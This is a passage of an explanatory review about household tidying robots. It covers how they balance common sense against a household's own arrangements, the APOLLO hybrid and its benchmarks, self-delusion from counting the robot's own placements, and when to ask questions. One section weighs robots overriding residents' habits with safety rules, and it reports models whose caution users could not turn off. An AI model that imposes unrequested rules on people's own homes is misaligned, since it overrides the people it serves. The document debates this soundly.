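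### Earlier occupants and people who disagree

Previous occupants may have placed some of the things a robot finds. A furnished flat might still contain the last tenant's mug, where that tenant kept it. The household's move-in date would help the robot recognise this, as would an inventory or photographs from that time. If the mug was already on the shelf, its position is weak evidence of the new household's preferences, unless they have since rearranged everything around it and left it where it was.

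Two current occupants who disagree can look like one inconsistent person. Suppose Ann keeps the mug on the bookshelf and Ben keeps it in the cupboard. The robot finds the mug on the shelf on two visits and finds the shelf empty on two others. The mixture model gives a probability of 0.19 that the household keeps mugs on the shelf, so the robot treats the two sightings as accidents. If it knew that Ann had put the mug away before both sightings, it could calculate the probability for her alone and get 0.84. Even without knowing who moved the mug, it might suspect a disagreement if the mug keeps moving between the same two places, since carelessness would probably scatter it more widely.

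Even when the robot knows what each person wants, it still has to decide where to put the mug. *EgoAsk* describes ownership as limiting what a robot may do with someone's belongings, so if the mug is Ann's, her preference should probably count for more. It is harder to decide whose preference should count for more when the object is shared.

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes representing each person's preferences as arguments that can support or attack one another. A program recalculates the strength of each argument when new information arrives. This method shows why one preference prevailed, but it has been tested only in a case study of a caregiver and a care recipient who disagree during a health assessment. The case study doesn't show whether two people would keep accepting a robot's decisions about their kitchen.

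### The robot's own placements

Once the robot starts tidying, it creates some of the arrangement itself. Suppose it has seen the mug on the bookshelf once, so the habit has a probability of 0.25. It then puts a mug there itself. If it counts that mug as another sighting the next morning, the probability rises to 0.84, although the robot has learned nothing new about the household.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error a self-delusion. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without knowing, so it picks at random. Because the expert's choices always revealed where the prize was, the model becomes certain that it has picked the right box, although the probability is still one half.

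The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). Let θ be where the household wants the mug, a the placement, and o what happens afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

If a member of the household placed the mug, the robot should use the first formula, because P(a | θ) reflects that person's knowledge of what they want. If the robot placed the mug, it should use the second formula, which leaves out that factor because, as Ortega and colleagues write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

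The robot can learn from how the household reacts to the mug on the bookshelf. Suppose they leave it there with probability 0.95 if they want it there and 0.6 if they don't, since people often can't be bothered to move things. If they leave it, the probability that they want it there rises from 0.25 to 0.34. If they move it to the cupboard, the probability falls to 0.04. The robot can learn much more from a correction than from the mug being left in place.

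A system that gives a language model a list of past placements could easily make this error, because "mug, bookshelf" looks the same whoever put the mug there. The designer should at least record who made each placement and test whether the model uses this information. Further training can also help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that retraining on the correct distribution removes the delusion, measured as the difference between the model's choices and those of a policy without the misleading link. The model can first learn the general structure of a task from recorded human behaviour, then lose the delusion later with little effort.

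Recommendation systems have a similar problem, since people can only rate films they have come across, often because the system suggested them. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) traces how recommendations affect ratings, then the preferences inferred from those ratings, then later recommendations, and derives a correction for this feedback. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) tries to recover people's true ratings from ones that a recommender has already influenced. A household robot that logs everything it moves needs such methods less. They would be more useful in a home where an earlier robot had tidied for years without keeping a log, because much of the arrangement might reflect that robot's idea of common sense.

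## When each source should prevail

Collin and Ayub's system, APOLLO, has an explicit rule for when general expectations and household evidence conflict. If a small model trained on a single household clearly favours one place for an object, APOLLO uses that place. Otherwise, a language model chooses. The language model is also given the household's past arrangements, so the choice is between household evidence alone and household evidence combined with common sense.

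### Switching between two models

The household model starts with no knowledge of objects or places. Collin and Ayub train it on five arrangements that the same person made in the same environment. They take up to six objects at a time out of an arrangement, and the model learns to put them back. It represents each object and each surface with an embedding of 32 numbers, and scores object x on surface s as

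score(x, s) = E(x) · [E(s) + c_s + α_s g] + b_s

E(x) and E(s) are the embeddings of the object and the surface. c_s is the average embedding of the objects already on that surface, and g is a similar average over the whole scene. α_s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the whole scene matters for this surface, and b_s lets the model favour some surfaces for every object. If bread and butter shared a shelf in the past, training tends to give them similar embeddings, so butter on the top shelf today raises that shelf's score for a new loaf. The model can also leave the object unplaced, which it treats as one more surface.

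The model turns the scores into probabilities, and APOLLO calculates the margin between the two highest. If the fridge gets 0.45 and the counter 0.35, the margin is 0.10. APOLLO sends an object to the language model if the margin is below a threshold, which Collin and Ayub set at 0.15 for one benchmark and 0.05 for another. It would therefore send this object to the language model only at the first threshold.

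On PARSEC, a benchmark of arrangements by 72 online workers, the hybrid put 61% of objects where the worker had. The household model and the language model, which followed the ContextSortLM method, each scored 59% alone. The hybrid sent 23% of objects to the language model, which made it about four times as fast as the language model alone. The household model's score is the more surprising result, because the model had no general knowledge and still matched a language model that had the same five arrangements plus common sense. A newer language model might do better.

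PARSEC doesn't test abstention, so Collin and Ayub built a second benchmark, APOR. Each scene is a whole room with three to six pieces of furniture and up to 20 objects, some of which the resident would leave unplaced. The 30 residents follow ten styles, such as keeping as much as possible on display or using only surfaces within easy reach. The language model in this test was Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Overall | Objects that have a place | Objects to leave unplaced |
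|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the household's examples | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Household model | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The language model was better at choosing a place, and the household model was much better at leaving things alone. All three methods scored low overall. Judging by the abstention rates that Collin and Ayub report for each style, a robot that never put anything away would score about 0.30, which is better than the language model and only 0.09 below the hybrid.

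The hybrid beat the household model in five of the ten styles, did worse in four and tied in one. In the most complex third of the rooms, it scored 0.33 and the household model scored 0.34. A small margin shows that the household model has low confidence, but not that the language model would do better. Since the language model is poor at abstaining, a designer could set a lower threshold for objects that the household model would leave alone.

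Switching also discards evidence. Suppose the household model gives the fridge a probability of 0.49, the counter 0.48 and the pantry 0.01. The top two are so close that the system uses the language model's choice instead, which may be the pantry despite its low probability in the household model. Multiplying the two models' probabilities would prevent this, but it would count the household's arrangements twice, because they are already part of the language model's input.

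Collin and Ayub also tested the models with some of the objects already in the room misplaced, either one out of five or two out of ten. With ten objects, the language model's overall score fell from 0.243 to 0.229, the hybrid's from 0.359 to 0.354 and the household model's from 0.370 to 0.369. With five, no score changed by more than 0.003. These effects are small, but the test added errors only to the current scene and not to the past arrangements, which are all the household model learns from.

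APOR's residents are also simulated. Collin and Ayub had Gemma, an open language model from Google, act out each style and arrange the objects, and they say that the results are not validated human preferences. Gemma's unusual households may well be tidier and more predictable than real ones. The abstention rates also partly reflect a design choice, because the researchers kept a random 40% of the objects Gemma had left unplaced and removed the rest.

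The thresholds need checking as well. Collin and Ayub chose them by trying different values on predictions the two models had already made, and they don't mention using a separate set of households for this. If they used the same cases to choose the thresholds and to report the scores, the hybrid was almost certain to score at least as well as either model alone, because a threshold of 0 makes it identical to the household model and one above 1 makes it identical to the language model. The hybrid led by 0.02 on PARSEC and 0.01 on APOR, and that lead could easily disappear in a test on new households.

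### Conditions for trusting each source

The stronger the common-sense prior, the more sightings it takes to outweigh it, as the pseudo-count formula shows. The two benchmarks suggest that the number also depends on how thinly the evidence is spread. On PARSEC, which has 93 kinds of object, the household model needed only five arrangements of one cupboard or fridge to match the language model. On APOR, which has 581 kinds spread over whole rooms, the household model put 17% of objects in the right place, compared with the language model's 30%.

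The sightings also have to be independent. Collin and Ayub create up to eight training scenes from each arrangement, which gives the model more examples to train on but no more evidence of the household's preferences, because the scenes all reflect the same decisions.

Household evidence is most valuable for objects that different people keep in different places, if each person is fairly consistent. In Kapelyukh and Johns' test, it helped with the fork but not with the plate.

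People may also agree about one aspect of a placement and disagree about another. Ramachandruni and Chernova point out that people largely agree on which objects are similar. This fits their finding that, when a scene is sparse, systems are better at grouping objects than at choosing surfaces. A robot can therefore often use common sense to decide that crumpets go with the bread, even when it needs evidence from the household to know where the bread goes.

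Common sense matters more when an object is new to the home. APOLLO's household model learns only from one person's arrangements, so it has no basis for relating crumpets to bread if those arrangements never included crumpets. Five arrangements of up to 20 objects can include at most 100 of APOR's 581 kinds, which may be why the hybrid sent 57% of objects to the language model on APOR. The household model could still produce a large margin for an unfamiliar object by chance, so a robot should check both the margin and whether it has seen the object in this home before. If the object is new, the language model should first look for a household rule that covers it, then fall back on where most people would put it.

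The current scene becomes more useful as more objects are put in place. With eight or twelve objects in place, Ramachandruni and Chernova found that ConSOR, which uses only the current scene, made about as many errors as TidyBot, which used one past arrangement. APOLLO's household model also scored higher overall on APOR with ten objects in place (0.370) than with five (0.296), but the extra context may have little to do with that rise. When more objects are in place, a larger share of the remaining ones should stay unplaced, and the household model is good at those.

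Evidence from the home also becomes less reliable with age. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each week that a household changes where it keeps its bread. The probability that a sighting from a year ago still reflects the current habit is then 0.98⁵², or about 0.35, and the robot could count it as 0.35 of a sighting. Four year-old sightings in the fridge would count as 1.4. With the earlier prior of 0.6 for the counter and 0.1 for the fridge, and κ at 5, the fridge's share would be 0.30, compared with 0.50 if the four sightings were recent. The counter's share would be 0.47, so the robot should go back to putting bread on the counter.

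Real households probably change their habits suddenly, such as when they buy a bigger fridge or have a baby, and the robot should discount old evidence more heavily after such an event. Collin and Ayub leave changing preferences to future work, so their results don't show how quickly evidence goes out of date.

The harm a mistake would cause can matter more than which explanation is most likely. Suppose a robot finds milk on the table and estimates a 70% chance that someone is still using it and a 30% chance that they forgot it. Putting away milk that someone is using causes 1 unit of annoyance, and letting forgotten milk spoil causes 5. The expected annoyance is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units if the robot leaves the milk out and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units if it puts the milk away, so it should put the milk away even though someone is probably still using it.

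### Safety norms and household habits

Physical limits constrain what a robot can do, however strong the household's preference. A household may always keep its bread on the top shelf, but a new loaf won't fit there if the shelf is full. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, by Li, Jiao and colleagues, handles preferences and physical limits separately. A language model drafts an arrangement based on the person's preferences, and another program works out exact positions and checks for collisions and unstable stacks. If there is a problem, the language model revises the plan. In tests with three to five objects on a dining table, the program avoided collisions every time, while a language model choosing the positions itself avoided them 57% of the time.

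A designer could treat some safety norms as constraints too. Suppose a household with a toddler keeps its painkillers on a low shelf beside the kettle. If the robot treats "keep medicine away from children" as a prior about where people store medicine, a few weeks of sightings will outweigh it, and the robot will put the next packet on the low shelf. The sightings are good evidence of where this household keeps its painkillers, but very little evidence about whether the toddler could be poisoned. If the robot instead treats the norm as a constraint, it will rule out every place the toddler can reach and use the household's habits to choose among the rest.

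A designer shouldn't count on a language model to apply such norms by itself. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models used in robotics on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each requiring a choice between actions that favoured different values, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave less weight to privacy.

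The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value differed from the one behind a model's default choice, each model picked a suitable action 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. A parent who asks such a robot to put safety first might therefore not get what they asked for, and an adult who accepts a risk might be unable to turn off the robot's caution. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better. Training one of the tested models on the benchmark raised its score in these cases from 18% to 78%.

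There are good reasons not to let safety norms override people's habits too readily. A woman who lives alone and has arthritis may keep her pills on the low shelf because she can't reach the high one, or because she forgets to take anything she can't see. Moving them out of a child's reach might make her miss doses, and no child lives there. She knows why the pills are on that shelf, and the robot may not. Even if she is taking a risk, it is her home and her health, and many people would resent a robot that overruled them. A designer who adds a rule about medicine may be tempted to add rules about wine, cigarettes or clutter.

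These objections are weaker when the arrangement endangers someone who didn't choose it, such as the toddler. They also apply more to moving people's things than to deciding where the robot puts new ones. The robot could refuse to put a new packet within the toddler's reach, but leave the old one where it is and warn the parents. An explicit instruction from an adult should count for more than a habit, because people often form habits without thinking about the risk. Household evidence still helps the robot decide whether the norm applies, since a cot or a high chair suggests that a young child lives there.

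### When to ask

Instead of choosing between the two sources, the robot can ask. Suppose its top place is right with probability p, a wrong placement costs L, and a question costs c. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If people always answer correctly, asking costs c, so the robot should ask when

p < 1 − c/L

If a wrong placement is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the robot should ask unless the probability that its placement is right is above 0.75. The earlier estimate that the household wants its crumpets in the fridge was about 0.75, so asking and putting them in the fridge would be about equally good. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, as it might be for medicine, the threshold rises to 0.99.

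People sometimes give wrong answers. If an answer is wrong with probability w and the robot follows it, the threshold becomes 1 − w − c/L. With w at 5%, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70 for the minor mistake and from 0.99 to 0.94 for the serious one. If the robot already has 96% confidence in where the medicine goes, following the answer would make it less reliable. It should combine the answer with its existing estimate, or ask again if the two conflict.

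Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a similar decision for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and has to work out why. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With these values, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 0.59 probability of being right. That threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

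Pathak and Krishna found that the open vision-language models they tested didn't behave this way. How often the models asked didn't reflect a fourfold change in the penalty for asking, and their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. In three of six combinations of model and type of failure, moving the "cannot be determined" option from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead of the model's confidence. A margin isn't a probability of being right, so the designer of a tidying robot would need to check how often placements with a given margin are right in real homes.

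A question can also be worth more or less than the simple formula implies. If the robot would otherwise make the same mistake with the next five loaves, the answer could prevent five wrong placements. With a penalty of 4 for each, the confidence the robot needs to act without asking rises from 0.75 to 0.95. But an answer that wouldn't change what the robot does is worth nothing, however uncertain the robot is.

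Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, a system that decides when to ask the user a question. A language model lists what the user might want and simulates how they would answer a question in each case. The system then estimates how much better it could do after hearing the answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than a system that always asked. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would react to the questions.

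In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the system after it acted. By REVOIR's estimate, asking first often had no advantage. Similarly, if moving a loaf of bread to the right shelf takes a household about as much effort as answering a question, guessing makes less work, because the household has to step in only when the guess is wrong. Guessing doesn't work for medicine that could end up within a toddler's reach, because the toddler may find it before anyone corrects the robot.

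The robot also has to consider how often it interrupts. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds a penalty, which is highest just after the previous question and falls with time. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, which is the same for an even choice between two shelves whether the object is a mug or a bottle of bleach. Spacing out the questions makes sense, but the rule should also account for how serious a mistake would be.

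A robot that asks too few questions can also be a burden. *Robots That Take Initiative* counts supervising an untrusted robot as a burden on the user, along with teaching it and answering its questions. If a robot never asks and often guesses wrong, people may feel they have to check everything it puts away.

### Asking while people use their things

*EgoAsk* (2026) presents a system that asks people about their belongings while they use them. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When an object stays in view, GPT-5 identifies household tasks the robot might later do with it and personal facts that would change how the robot did them. It removes the facts it already has, then scores each of the rest from 0 to 2 on both relevance to the user's current activity and usefulness. The system multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result.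 For example, it might ask someone drinking from a cup what they usually drink from it.

These scores don't include the probability that the robot could already guess the answer. If the cup is always beside the coffee machine, asking about it may not be worth the interruption. A designer could combine the system's choice of topic with the act-or-ask calculation, so that the robot asks only when neither common sense nor the arrangement of the home gives a reliable enough answer.

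The researchers had 18 people, aged 19 to 33, tidy three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. In one round, participants decided what to teach the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they finished tidying, and in a third, it asked during the task. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean a greater burden.

| Measure | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
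|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Questions from the robot made it easier to know what to teach, and asking during the task reduced the need to remember what had happened. Both effects were statistically significant, but the differences in interruption and overall workload were not. A direct comparison still suggested that questions during the task interrupted people more than questions afterwards. Some of the interruption came from slow processing, which could delay a question about one object until the user had moved on to the next. When the robot asked afterwards, participants also answered all the questions in one batch, away from the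 table, so the delay may not explain all of the extra effort of remembering.

One participant was happy to answer questions on the spot about things whose place varies, but not about those with a fixed place. This fits the case for asking about places that vary, since a robot can learn fixed ones by looking. However, the study lasted a single session, used objects that participants were asked to treat as their own, and didn't measure whether the robot had recorded the right information.

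Another participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. This matters because a robot can misunderstand a correct answer. If someone says they are keeping the bread in the fridge this week because of the heat, and the robot records that they always keep it there, it will keep putting the bread in the fridge after the weather cools. If the robot repeated the recorded rule to the user, they could correct it.
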